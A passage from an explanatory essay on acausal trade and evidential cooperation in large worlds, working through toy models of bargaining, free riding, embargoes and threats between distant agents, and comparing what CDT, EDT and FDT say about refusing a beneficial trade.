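Armstrong considers two agents in symmetric positions. Each can help the other, but loses more utility with each further bit of help. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, raising it further lowers its own utility by x per unit, so giving x lowers its own utility by x²/2 in total. Armstrong assumes that a fair deal benefits both agents equally, which here means that both give the same amount.

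If the partner exists with probability p, an agent that gives x expects p × x in return, for an expected net gain of (p × x) − x²/2. This gain is largest when x equals p, where the agent would lose as much by giving slightly more as it would expect to get back.

| Chance that the partner exists | Help given | Cost | Expected help received | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
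| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When the chance falls by half, the gain falls to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease" because the partner is less likely to be there and both agents therefore give less. Imperfect dependence has the same effect. If p is 0.5 and the dependence is 0.8, we replace p with their product, 0.4, and the gain from helping is 0.08.

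The gain never reaches zero in this model, because the first bit of help takes almost nothing from the helper. In the all-or-nothing example, a slightly less likely partner could end the trade. How fast the gain falls depends on the cost curve. Treutlein found roughly the same double decrease when the returns to an agent's resources followed a square root, but a slower decline when they followed a logarithm.

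More partners can make up for some of this. If all the agents are certain to exist and each helps every other separately, an agent with n partners gains n/2. It gains more if a single act can help several of them at once, as in the green staples example.

The double decrease might not occur if agents could make a deal before any of them knew who would exist. Armstrong describes this on LessWrong as a negotiation between disembodied souls, who agree to maximise a sum of everyone's utilities, each weighted by that agent's chance of existing. He mostly sets the idea aside, since an agent that already exists may see no reason to honour such a deal with agents that may not exist. He also considers agents that join a trade only if they expect to gain, given the partners they think are likely. They are less willing to join than the souls would be, which reduces the amount of trade further.

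### Cooperating with many agents at once

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld proposed in 2017, applies the same reasoning to a very large universe. If there are enough civilisations beyond our reach, some of them probably contain agents who reason much as we do. If we cooperate with agents whose values differ from ours, we then have evidence that those who reason like us cooperate too. Treutlein treats ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which similarity connects the agents' choices, and he doesn't think there is a principled line between the two.

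Chi and Aldred illustrate ECL with a toy model of 1,000,000 agents. From one agent's point of view, 10,000 agents, including itself, share its values, and the other 990,000 have neutral values. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth of value spread evenly over everyone's values. The agent's choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if they share values and by 0.001 if they don't. These increases correspond to q1 minus q0.

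| Expected value for the agent's own goals from | If it keeps | If it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Other agents with its values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| Agents with different values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

The agent should therefore share. Its choice makes a difference of only a tenth of a percentage point to each stranger, but there are a great many strangers.

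The cost of sharing is also different here. The agent gives up its own dollar, but most of the $21 cost comes from its evidence that other agents with its values are giving up theirs too. The costs and benefits both grow with the agent's influence on others, so in a large enough population, whether sharing is worthwhile depends only on the ratio of its influence on agents with different values to its influence on agents with the same values. With these payoffs, sharing is worthwhile if that ratio is at least about a third.

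A million agents is only just enough to make sharing worth more than keeping. If both influences were a hundred times smaller, keeping would be worth about $1.20 and sharing about $0.33.

In the model, weak dependence on many agents can be enough. But the 0.002 and the 0.001 are assumptions, so the model isn't evidence that we have the right kind of dependence. Chi and Aldred expect good reasoning to converge to some extent, which would connect our choices with those of quite alien agents, but they acknowledge that this is contested. They also report that a larger share of like-minded agents strengthens the case for cooperation in some models and weakens it in others. The discussion of another copy of the piece, *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, includes a concession to a sceptical reader that ECL matters much less to people who care little about what happens beyond their reach.

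Treutlein's model makes the uncertainty more explicit. Each player is a separate universe, and its "type" consists of its values and circumstances. A player knows its own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. With many players, what a player does for itself hardly affects the total across all universes. A type benefits from a compromise if its expected gains from other types' cooperation exceed its expected losses from its own cooperation, with both weighted by how common the player thinks each type is.

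Suppose that under a compromise, an agent loses 1 for every player of its own type and gains 3 for every player of another type. If the agent thinks 80 per cent of players share its type, it expects to lose 0.8 and gain 0.6 per player, so it should decline. It breaks even at 75 per cent. If it is certain everyone shares its type, there is nothing to trade. Trade may also be harder between agents who disagree about which types are common, and Treutlein compares this to a tax.

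Whether cooperation is worthwhile can also depend on the number of players. In another of Treutlein's examples, a player can produce 3 for its own type and nothing for the other, or 2 for each. Any other player is equally likely to be of either type. With one other player, an agent can expect at most 4 if it cooperates, but 4.5 if both are selfish. With ten others, it can expect 22 if everyone cooperates and 18 if everyone is selfish. Cooperating reduces what the agent produces for its own type by 1 in both cases, but with ten others that loss is a much smaller part of the total.

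The partner who repays the agent need not be the one it helps. Chi and Aldred imagine three agents who all reason alike and know it:

- A can keep $1 or give B $4.
- B can keep $1 or give C $5.
- C can keep $2 or give A $7.

No two of A, B and C can help each other. But if all three see their choice as between keeping and giving, then A's giving is evidence that C gives. A gets $7 if they all give and $1 if they all keep, and B and C also do better if they all give. Treutlein adds that larger networks like this may contain free riders, and that the other members may do better without them.

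### Dividing the gains

Two agents who both stand to gain from a trade may have many possible bargains to choose from. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend some of it on the other's goal. Alice's utility is the number of units the two of them spend on her goal. Bob gets √(2y) from y units spent by either agent on his goal, so the first units each agent spends add the most to his utility.

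Without trade, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Both can do better if Alice spends a little on Bob's goal, where the first units achieve a lot, and Bob moves some of his own spending to Alice's. An efficient bargain has them spend equal amounts on Bob's goal. Otherwise, shifting some of that spending from the larger contributor to the smaller one would help Bob without hurting Alice.

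| Bargain | Each spends on Bob's goal | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Alice | 1.25 | 12.50 | 3.16 |
| Nash | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Best for Bob | 2.50 | 10.00 | 4.47 |

Alice takes all the gains in the first row, and Bob takes them all in the last. A continuous range of bargains between these two would benefit both of them, and none is preferable to another on grounds of efficiency.

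Oesterheld argued that agents can get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Treutlein proves a version of this for agents whose utilities add up across universes. Under certain smoothness conditions, they lose some possible gain if two of them use different weights. The agents still have to choose the weights, and a utility function has no natural scale. Doubling all of Bob's utilities leaves his preferences unchanged but doubles his weight in the sum.

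Oesterheld suggests, among other options, rescaling the utility functions so that they all have the same variance, meaning that they vary equally widely across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. In his example, the first player can give up 1 unit so that the second gains 3, and the second has no way to repay. Their utilities vary equally widely, so the rule requires the first player to make the sacrifice, even though an agent that was free to decline would do so.

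He prefers to choose the bargain directly. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, is the bargain with the largest product of the agents' gains, among those that leave everyone at least as well off as before. The scale used to measure each agent's gains doesn't affect which bargain is chosen, since doubling Bob's numbers doubles every product.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. In this example, it is better for Bob. Treutlein thinks it is less suitable for ECL, partly because it can give too little to agents who share a goal by treating them like a single agent.

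Agents who can't communicate also have to arrive at the same rule. This favours a rule that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Treutlein argues for the Nash solution on the grounds that it follows from a few plausible axioms, that several models of ordinary haggling lead to it, and that it is simple enough for distant civilisations to discover. He also found over ten times as many papers on it as on its rival on Google Scholar, though he admits that Nash's fame and the rule's head start may explain some of this. I think this is the weakest part of his case, since we can infer little about anyone else from the habits of economists on Earth.

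A mismatch between rules may do little harm. If Alice acts on the bargain that is best for her and Bob acts on the one that is best for him, Alice gets 11.25 and Bob gets about 3.82, so both still do better than without trade. Treutlein gives an example in which a mismatch leaves one player worse off than without a compromise. The two players would get nothing without a compromise and should get 1 each with one. The first player takes 2 for itself and reduces the other's payoff by 1, expecting the other to do the same. The second player gives each of them 0.5, expecting the first to do the same. The first ends up with 2.5 and the second with −0.5. Treutlein doubts that this would happen often, because it requires both players to face exactly the same constant rate of exchange, and even then an equal split stands out.

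### What happens if bargaining fails

The Nash solution measures gains from a "disagreement point", the outcome if the agents reach no bargain. Suppose two agents can share 10 units. If both would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. If the first would get 4 without a deal and the second nothing, the split becomes 7 and 3. An agent therefore gets more if its own fallback is better or its partner's is worse.

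When ordinary bargaining fails, the parties walk away, but ECL involves no talks, so it isn't obvious what the fallback, or "disagreement point", should be. The natural choice is for every agent to pursue its own goals in its own universe, which for the sculptor and the planter means one statue and one tree. The alternative is a "threat point", at which agents choose their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions. Treutlein shows that with a threat point, the Nash solution can leave an agent worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. He doesn't think coercion should matter to ECL, which involves no explicit threats, but he leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

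With three or more agents, some may also do better by making a separate deal among themselves. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable in this way. Two agents that cooperate can even, as a side effect, leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The third agent may then be unable to fall back on the outcome in which nobody trades, whatever it decides.

Treutlein's model does not settle which bargain the agents will reach. It uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a "dependency equilibrium", in which each agent's action is the best one given what that action indicates about the others. Treutlein proves that any definite plan is such an equilibrium if every agent does at least as well under it as when all pursue their own goals. Most of the bargains open to Alice and Bob meet this condition, including very lopsided ones.

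### When the terms are too poor

A trade that could benefit both sides may still be worth declining on the terms available. In the example with 10 units, the agent makes a net gain of 0.4 by giving up 2 to help. Suppose the partner responds only to agents that give up 2.5. The agent would then end up with 10.2 by helping and 10.3 by not helping, so it should decline, although it would have gained from a trade that required less than 2.4.

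A rational agent might decline terms that are only slightly better for it than no trade. Suppose the trade is worth 2.4 to the agent. If the partner can predict that the agent will give up anything less than that in return, it has a reason to ask for 2.39 and keep almost all the gains. An agent that predictably holds out for a fairer share gives the partner a reason to ask for less. But if the partner has a different idea of fairness and also holds out, they both lose a trade that would have benefited them.

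Armstrong writes on LessWrong that he expects agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to join the largest trading networks but earn less from each partner. A stricter agent would get more from each trade but have fewer partners. Which does better depends on how many potential partners there are and how much their ideas of a fair split differ, and an agent would have to estimate both without meeting any of these partners.

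## Why declining an offer leaves an agent no worse off than having no partner

An agent that turns down poor terms, or holds out for better ones and never gets them, loses only its partner's help, as long as the partner only ever adds to what other agents have.

An offer is a conditional policy that leaves the other agent better off than it would be with no partner if it complies, and no worse off if it doesn't. For example, the planter makes an offer if his policy is to carve ten statues for a sculptor who plants trees, and otherwise to grow his own tree.

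1. An agent that declines an offer gives nothing up, so it keeps everything it would have had without a partner. (We assume for now that thinking about the offer is free.)
2. The partner takes nothing away from an agent that declines. If it did, its policy wouldn't be an offer.
3. So an agent that declines ends up with its no-partner baseline, plus any help that the partner gives it anyway.
4. The agent can decline any trade that it expects to be worse than declining. If it accepts only the others, it can always expect at least its baseline.

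As one forum commenter put it, acausal trades are similar to normal ones: "You only accept the good ones."

Take the earlier example in which an agent with 10 units can give up 2 in the hope of help worth 6. If q0 is 0.1, the possible results are these:

| | If the partner's help comes | If no help comes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 14 (45% chance) | 8 (55% chance) | 10.7 |
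| Agent declines | 16 (5% chance) | 10 (95% chance) | 10.3 |
| No partner | – | 10 | 10 |

The refuser's 10.3 is above the baseline of 10 and below the trader's 10.7. By refusing, it gives up only an expected gain of 0.4.

Declining is also safer than the expected results suggest, because the agent that declines never ends up with less than 10, while the agent that helps ends up with 8 more often than not. Accepting only good trades keeps an agent's expected result from falling below what it would get by declining, but its actual result can still be lower. The agent can also misjudge which trades are good. If the partner would repay help with probability 0.6 instead of the estimated 0.9, the agent that helps can expect only 9.8. So step 4, unlike steps 1 to 3, requires good judgement about partners.

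The first three steps don't depend on a decision theory either. CDT and EDT disagree about what the agent would have gained by helping, but they agree about what it has after declining. Under EDT, declining is also evidence that similar agents decline, but if those agents only withhold help, the agent still has its baseline.

Step 2 is true by definition, so the proof can't show whether any actual partner fits the definition. The argument about acausal trade assumes that the partner makes no threats, that trades among other agents don't harm the refuser, and that the partner's resources would not have helped the refuser anyway. Similarly, a new shop down the road can't make you worse off if you never go in, unless the owner breaks the windows of people who walk past, the customers keep you awake, or the shop replaced a park you liked.

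If the first premise is false, the argument fails. A partner that destroys 3 of the agent's units whenever it foresees a refusal can leave the agent with 7, and declining the trade doesn't let the agent avoid that loss. The other two premises can fail even if no one wants to harm the agent.

### When other agents' trades do harm

Suppose a shepherd on a third island wants the world to contain as few trees as possible, so each tree counts as −1 for him. The world gains one tree if the sculptor and the planter each work for themselves, and ten if they trade. Neither of them has anything against the shepherd, and they may never have thought about him.

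He may be able to prevent their trade by giving the sculptor a better deal. Suppose he could carve twelve statues, but the quarrying would spoil pasture that matters as much to him as four trees. He carves them only if the sculptor plants no trees. She then gets thirteen statues, twelve of his and one of her own, instead of the ten she would get from the planter. The planter foresees this and grows his single tree.

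| | Trees | Shepherd's result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trades | 1 | −1 |
| The other two trade and the shepherd stays out | 10 | −10 |
| The shepherd trades with the sculptor | 1 | −5 |

The shepherd does better by trading than by staying out, but either way he does worse than if no one had ever thought of acausal trade. When he trades, he gives something up in exchange for most of what he would otherwise have had without a trade.

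Whether staying out has left the shepherd below his no-partner baseline depends on how we define that baseline. The sculptor's baseline was the same whether the planter didn't exist or never took her into account, but the shepherd's differs between the two cases. If the other two didn't exist, there would be no new trees, and he would get 0. If they existed but never took him into account, they would still trade, and he would get −10.

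The proof shows only that if the shepherd stays out, he is exactly as well off as he would be among traders who had never heard of him. This is a much weaker assurance than it first seemed, because the proof doesn't guarantee that he does as well as he would if nobody traded.

Treutlein studies this problem using the core, a concept from game theory. A bargain is in the core if no group of agents could all do better by leaving it and making their own arrangements. What a group can get by leaving depends on what everyone else does next. Treutlein shows that if the others go back to pursuing their own goals separately, the core can be empty, meaning that for every bargain, some group would rather leave. This can happen because two agents' cooperation sometimes hurts a third, as it hurts the shepherd. Treutlein considers the possibility of an empty core a strong argument against treating "everyone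 pursues their own goals" as the fallback when bargaining fails.

Treutlein gets a different result if a group that leaves has to expect the others to choose, from the plans that are efficient for themselves, whichever is worst for the group. This excludes threats. He proves that at least one stable bargain then always exists, provided that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe. He builds on this proof to suggest a different fallback that guarantees stability. An agent thinking of staying out should likewise consider what the others will do without it, and they may well trade with one another.

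How common such harm would be depends on how often agents' goals conflict. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, discusses this harm in large groups that pool resources to fund things all their members value. In its example, a group coordinates on punishing wrongdoers excessively, and an outsider who thinks the punishment is bad would have preferred the members to spend the resources on themselves. Forethought doesn't expect this effect to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. That is plausible for people, but harder to judge for distant agents whose values we can only guess.

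### When the help would have come anyway

The third premise can fail even if nobody produces anything the refuser dislikes. In another of Forethought's examples, a group agrees to leave large stretches of space as nature preserves, which an outsider might consider worthless but not bad. If the members had instead spent those resources on their own consumption, the outsider would have valued that slightly, because the outsider thinks it is good when people enjoy themselves. The trade therefore replaces something the outsider values slightly with something the outsider doesn't value at all.

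An agent who is free to refuse any deal can still be made worse off by a deal between two others. Suppose the planter likes statues a little and, without a partner, would spend a fifth of the year carving two of them. The sculptor's no-partner baseline is then three statues, his two and her one. A third islander offers to grow a great many trees for the planter if he spends the whole year building walls, and he accepts. The sculptor is left with one statue, even though she was free to refuse any deal with the planter.

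The case is different if the planter stops carving because he has realised that the sculptor might plant trees in return for his statues. He carves ten if she plants trees and none if she doesn't. This is a threat by our definition, because refusing leaves her with one statue instead of three, even though it looks like the ordinary offer, in which he merely withholds a favour. To tell the two cases apart, she would need to know what he would have done if he had never thought about her, and she can't observe that.

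### Embargoes

Critch suggests that agents that object to certain trades might refuse some kinds of trade as an embargo, to promote a norm. He thinks distant civilisations could agree on norms as well as trades, including norms against harming outsiders, and that such norms are as simple to write down as trades.

Suppose the planter gains nine trees overall from his deal with the sculptor and two from each of his deals with six other islanders. If all six refuse to deal with anyone who takes part in a trade that harms the shepherd, he would lose twelve trees by keeping the deal that gains him nine. If he can predict their refusal, he gives up the deal with the sculptor.

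Each of the six withholds a favour from him but has not threatened him, so he is no worse off than if they had never taken him into account. The proof therefore applies to him too, and he loses only the gain from trading with them.

Each of the six gives up whatever they were gaining from the planter by joining the embargo. The embargo would still work with only five of them, because he would lose ten trees to keep nine. Each islander may therefore be tempted to keep dealing with him and leave the embargo to the other five. If two of them do, the planter loses only eight trees, so he keeps his deal with the sculptor.

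They would also need to agree on which trades to refuse. Critch expects many civilisations to share norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone else's territory, because living things need boundaries to exist. But he admits he can't give a complete list, and he doesn't think such norms would be compelling enough for everyone to follow automatically. Agents that can't communicate and each refuse different trades would lose the gains from those trades without putting much pressure on anyone.

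### Free riders

An islander who leaves the embargo to the others is a kind of free rider. The refuser's 10.3 in the worked example also includes a little free riding, because 0.3 of it comes from the chance that the partner helps an agent that gives nothing.

Traders who can examine every possible partner can keep this chance low. But one participant in a forum discussion doubts that anyone could examine every partner in a very large universe, because it would contain too many civilisations to simulate. Each civilisation could simulate only a sample, estimate what civilisations in general want and how they behave, and use that estimate to decide how to trade. A civilisation outside the sample might then get the same help whether or not it gave any, so it would have an incentive to give nothing. If enough civilisations reasoned this way, trade might break down altogether.

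Another participant replied that a larger universe also contains more civilisations to run simulations. If each one simulates a million others, then on average a million others simulate each one, however many there are. Even if each civilisation picked only ten others at random, only about 1 in 22,000 would go unsimulated.

The harder problem is that most of the civilisations you simulate and help will never simulate you, so you can't rely on them to repay you directly. If there are a trillion civilisations and each simulates a random sample of a million, you can expect only one of the million in your sample to be simulating you.

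The reply therefore proposes that each civilisation help the ones it simulates only if it sees them helping the ones they simulate. If A sees B helping C, A helps B, so B is rewarded even though C never does anything for B. A free rider helps no one, so whoever simulates it gives it nothing. The participant who proposed this thought it would be stable once in place, but wasn't sure that civilisations could reach that point.

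Suppose A sees B refusing to help C. If C is a free rider, B was right to refuse, and A shouldn't hold it against B. To find out, A has to check how C treats the civilisations that C simulates, and perhaps how those treat others. These checks could go on endlessly, much as they do when two programs simulate each other. A small chance of helping without checking might stop the regress here too, or the civilisations might be able to prove something about the rule as a whole.

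The same participant suggested a shortcut. When A simulates B, and the simulated B starts running simulations of its own, A could insert A's world as one of them to see how B treats A in particular. This was supposed to guarantee trade in both directions, but that seems too strong, because the real B may never have simulated A. In that case, A would learn how B would treat it but might still get nothing from B.

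In some cases nobody can exclude free riders, however closely they look. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001, no matter who provides it.

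| What this person does | What everyone else does | This person's result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the galaxy for simulations | Keeps theirs | 1 |
| Gives the galaxy to the shared good | Gives theirs | 1,000 |
| Keeps the galaxy for simulations | Gives theirs | About 1,001 |
| Gives the galaxy to the shared good | Keeps theirs | 0.001 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a million players. Everyone does a thousand times better if all of them give, but each does slightly better still by keeping their own galaxy while the rest give. The others can't withhold the shared good from a free rider, who benefits as long as it exists.

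Forethought argues that evidential cooperation in large worlds removes the incentive to free-ride. An agent who keeps her galaxy has evidence that agents who reason like her keep theirs too, so she can't expect to be the only one who does. With these payoffs, giving is better if her choice is certain to match those of at least a thousand other people. A much weaker connection is enough if it extends to more people. For example, the benefit also just outweighs her loss if her giving makes each of 100,000 others 1 percentage point more likely to give.

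But this removes the incentive only for agents whose choices are connected and who count that connection as a reason to act. A person who reasons differently from the others can still expect them to give while she keeps her galaxy. So can a person who follows CDT, even if her choice is connected to theirs.

Agents could also make their help depend on how many others help. People sometimes do this with an assurance contract, in which each person promises to contribute if and only if enough others do. Forethought is sceptical that such contracts can fund shared goods on a large scale. If everyone has to sign, one mistaken or stubborn person can stop the contract from taking effect. If 90 per cent is enough, each person has a reason to sign only if their signature has a fair chance of making the difference. In Forethought's models, assurance contracts usually fail in populations of thousands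 to tens of millions unless the gains are extremely large. Those models concern people who can read and sign a contract, whereas agents with no contact would first have to guess the threshold.

### The double decrease

Refusals also affect the agents that keep trading. In what Armstrong calls the "double decrease", agents that doubt their partners exist also give less themselves. The same thing happens when the partners exist but refuse.

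We can see this by extending his model to eleven agents, each of which can help any of the other ten separately. Giving x to one of them still lowers the giver's payoff by x²/2. Suppose five agents refuse, and the other six agents' choices match one another but have no connection with the refusers' choices.

| | Each trader gives | Each trader receives in total | Each trader's cost | Each trader's gain | Each refuser receives |
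|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven trade | 1 to each of 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Five refuse, and the traders know which | 1 to each of 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Five refuse, and the traders know only how many | 0.5 to each of 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3 |

If traders know who refuses, they leave the refusers out, because agents in Armstrong's model on LessWrong have no responsibility to increase another's utility without some increase in return. If half the agents refuse, each trader loses half its partners and only half its gains. The refusers gain nothing from the trade, just as if they had no partner.

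If the traders know how many agents refuse but not which ones, half of what they give goes to agents that give nothing back. They therefore give each agent half as much, and each trader's gain falls to a quarter of what it was, or 1.25. Each refuser gets 3, more than twice as much. If eight of a trader's ten possible partners refused, the trader's gain would be 0.2, a twenty-fifth of the original.

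These figures assume that the traders correctly estimate how many agents will refuse. If a trader still gives 1 to each of the ten others when five of them refuse, it spends 5 and receives 5, so it gains nothing. If eight refuse, it spends 5 and receives 2, ending 3 below its baseline. So an agent can safely decline, but unexpected refusals can leave the traders worse off.

The double decrease can also occur when everyone knows who refuses, as long as one act can help several partners at once. Suppose that a trader can give up x²/2 of its own utility to raise every other trader's utility by x, perhaps by making something they all like. With ten partners, each trader does best to choose x = 10 and gains 50. With five partners, each chooses x = 5 and gains 12.5. A trader that loses half its partners therefore loses three quarters of its gain, because its work now benefits fewer agents that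 help it in return.

In these examples the traders cut back but never stop. If each agent must contribute either in full or not at all, one refusal can end all trade in a network. Suppose there are six agents, and each one's contribution is worth 1 to each of the other contributors. Contributing lowers the first agent's utility by 0.5, the second's by 1.5, the third's by 2.5, the fourth's by 3.5 and the last two agents' by 4.5 each. If all six contribute, each receives 5, so they all gain.

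If one of the two agents with a cost of 4.5 refuses, the remaining five each receive 4. That is less than the other agent's cost, so it leaves too. The remaining four each receive 3, and the agent with a cost of 3.5 leaves. The agents with costs of 2.5 and 1.5 follow for the same reason, and the first agent has nobody left to trade with. I chose these costs so that the network would collapse completely. A network with larger gains could survive a few refusals.

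Agents in separate places can't observe one another, so an expected refusal does as much damage as a real one. One forum writer proposed a modification that would stop a particular agent from trading acausally, then wondered whether merely proposing it had reduced everyone else's trade. If such modifications are possible, every trader should expect fewer partners and offer less. A commenter replied that any such effect would be small, since few people were trading this way to begin with.

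Armstrong writes that a network could be smaller if some agents are deliberately designed not to trade, or if agents have incompatible goals or conflicting ideas of fairness. In a LessWrong post on unusual agents, he allows that there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and wants sufficiently different things. But he also thinks there could be so many potential agents that a great deal of trade happens anyway. He thinks their number would probably have to be enormous to make up for the guesswork involved.

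When the network shrinks, an agent that refuses every trade loses at most some free help. An agent that declines one trade but takes part in others could lose more, because its remaining partners may give less if they expect many others to refuse.

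## Whether a rational agent would refuse a beneficial trade

An agent that refuses an offer gets its baseline payoff. Refusing looks like a mistake if trading would have given the agent more, but decision theorists disagree about what trading would have given it, and therefore about whether refusing is a mistake.

Suppose the sculptor is certain that the planter exists. The planter thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he carves ten statues if she plants trees, and a 10 per cent chance if she doesn't. The dependence is 0.8, so by the gain condition she gains the value of 8 statues by planting and gives up the value of one. Should she plant?

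### The gain condition under each theory

For an evidential sculptor, q1 and q0 are conditional probabilities. She plants trees because she would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 statues if she learned that she had planted, but only 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, including her own, if she learned that she had carved.

A causal sculptor replaces q1 and q0 with a single probability, r, because nothing she does affects whether the planter carves. She expects 10r statues if she plants and 10r + 1 if she carves, so carving is better by one statue whatever r is. She may agree that planters carve for 90 per cent of the sculptors who plant, but she doesn't think this figure measures what her planting would achieve.

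Under FDT, q1 is the probability that the planter carves if the sculptor's decision procedure outputs "plant", and under UDT it is the probability that he carves if planting is her policy. If he predicted her by working through her reasoning, an FDT sculptor also expects 9 statues from planting and 2 from carving. But he may have used another method. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor isn't running anyone's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent treats the connection between her choice and the prediction as only statistical and takes both boxes.

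Evidential agents can also lose their reason to trade. If the planter based his prediction only on the fact that northern sculptors usually plant, and the sculptor knows this and knows that she is northern, her choice gives her no further evidence about his prediction. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) counts a case as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the agent knows about herself or the predictor's method changes how reliable she thinks the prediction is, given her choice.

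| How the planter predicts her | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| By working through her reasoning | Refuses | Trades | Trades |
| From a trait she can't detect in herself | Refuses | Trades | Refuses |
| From a trait she knows she has, and knows he used | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

### The case for refusing

The causal sculptor's argument is a dominance argument, which favors an act because it is better than the other in every circumstance that she can't influence. Elga (2021) states the conditions in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. If an agent is certain that she has no influence over whether some proposition is true, and she prefers one act to another both if the proposition is true and if it is false, she should choose the act she prefers. Here the proposition is that the planter carved, and the preferred act is carving.

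We can also imagine a friend who can see the planter's island and wants the sculptor to get as many statues as possible. He would want her to carve an eleventh statue if he saw ten there, and at least one if he saw none, so she knows what he would advise without hearing from him.

Neal thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted 57 years without agreement because philosophers haven't considered it in concrete terms. A predictor using ordinary statistical patterns could be accurate enough for CDT and EDT to disagree. He argues that common sense about causes clearly applies in such a case, and that the agent should take both boxes. He reaches the same verdict on the Prisoner's Dilemma, though he notes that the usual assumptions exclude most people's actual motives. His argument depends on readers sharing his intuition once they consider a realistic case, but an agent who follows EDT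 and has seen the predictor's record may not share it.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends refusal even when the other agent is a twin. In his example, two clones each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. He accepts that clones who stay silent do better than clones who confess, but still thinks a clone who cares only about her own sentence should confess. On this view, it would be better to be irrational in some situations.

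Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, and one of his main complaints is that an FDT agent has to imagine something impossible. If the sculptor's procedure outputs "carve", then to evaluate planting she has to suppose that it outputs "plant", which is mathematically false. By the ordinary rules of mathematics, anything follows from such a falsehood, including that the planter carves ten statues and that he carves none. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to reason from such suppositions, so FDT has no agreed way to calculate the probability that he would help her if she took the act she doesn't choose. Schwarz wonders why she couldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who plants, which is possible.

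MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which systems run the same procedure. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two compute the same thing if the foreign sign means "positive" and different things if it means "negative", but nothing inside the machines determines which it means. Similarly, whether the planter's model of the sculptor runs her procedure could depend on how somebody interprets it. MacAskill also imagines changing a simple physical process, in tiny steps, into a full predictor. At some step an FDT agent would have to switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

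These are serious problems for FDT. They don't affect an evidential sculptor, who needs only conditional probabilities. A causalist has to rely on dominance to reject her reason for planting.

### Why ain'cha rich?

Philosophers use the "why ain'cha rich" argument to ask why refusers have so few statues if refusing is rational. Suppose 100 sculptors plant and 100 carve, and each has a planter whose predictions are 90 per cent accurate.

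| | Planter carved | Planter grew a tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sculptors who plant | 90 of them get 10 statues | 10 of them get 0 | 9 |
| 100 sculptors who carve | 10 of them get 11 statues | 90 of them get 1 | 2 |

On average, sculptors who plant get 9 statues and those who carve get 2. The causalist compares sculptors whose planters did the same thing. If the planter carved, a sculptor gets 11 statues by carving and 10 by planting. If he didn't, a sculptor gets 1 by carving and 0 by planting. She thinks the sculptors who plant have more statues only because their planters gave them better opportunities, and that each of them passed up a statue by not carving.

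Both comparisons are correct, so we can't use the figures to decide which one should guide a choice. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes that we imagine making a whole population follow a theory, perhaps through education, and see how its members do. On the islands, the result would depend on timing. If every sculptor learned EDT before the planters made their predictions, the planters would foresee more trees and carve more statues. If they learned it afterwards, each sculptor who changed her mind would just lose a statue.

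Schwarz makes a similar distinction between comparing how agents do in a given situation and also counting which situations they get into. He grants that purely selfish FDT agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours. But he prefers to test a theory on a wide range of problems, no matter how those problems came about, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one.

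Lifetime success also depends on who else is around. If someone punished agents for following FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent. A reader of Schwarz's review replied that someone could punish the followers of any theory, so this hardly counts against FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. Schwarz answers that causalists won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box. Causalists could make the same complaint about the islands, where ten of the statues depend on the planter.

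A causalist can accept much of the argument from riches and still recommend refusal. MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and characters separately, each by its effects. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act, but if others can tell what sort of person someone is, the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Similarly, a sculptor on the islands does best to have the character of a trader, but acts irrationally whenever she trades. The view therefore gives no single answer to whether a rational agent would refuse.

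Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants. To build an agent that succeeds in our world, he would design a causal agent that cares about others. A sculptor who valued a tree at more than a tenth of a statue would plant ten trees on causal grounds, even if the planter gave her nothing in return. If he predicted that she would plant them, she would also get his statues.

### Bets on the past

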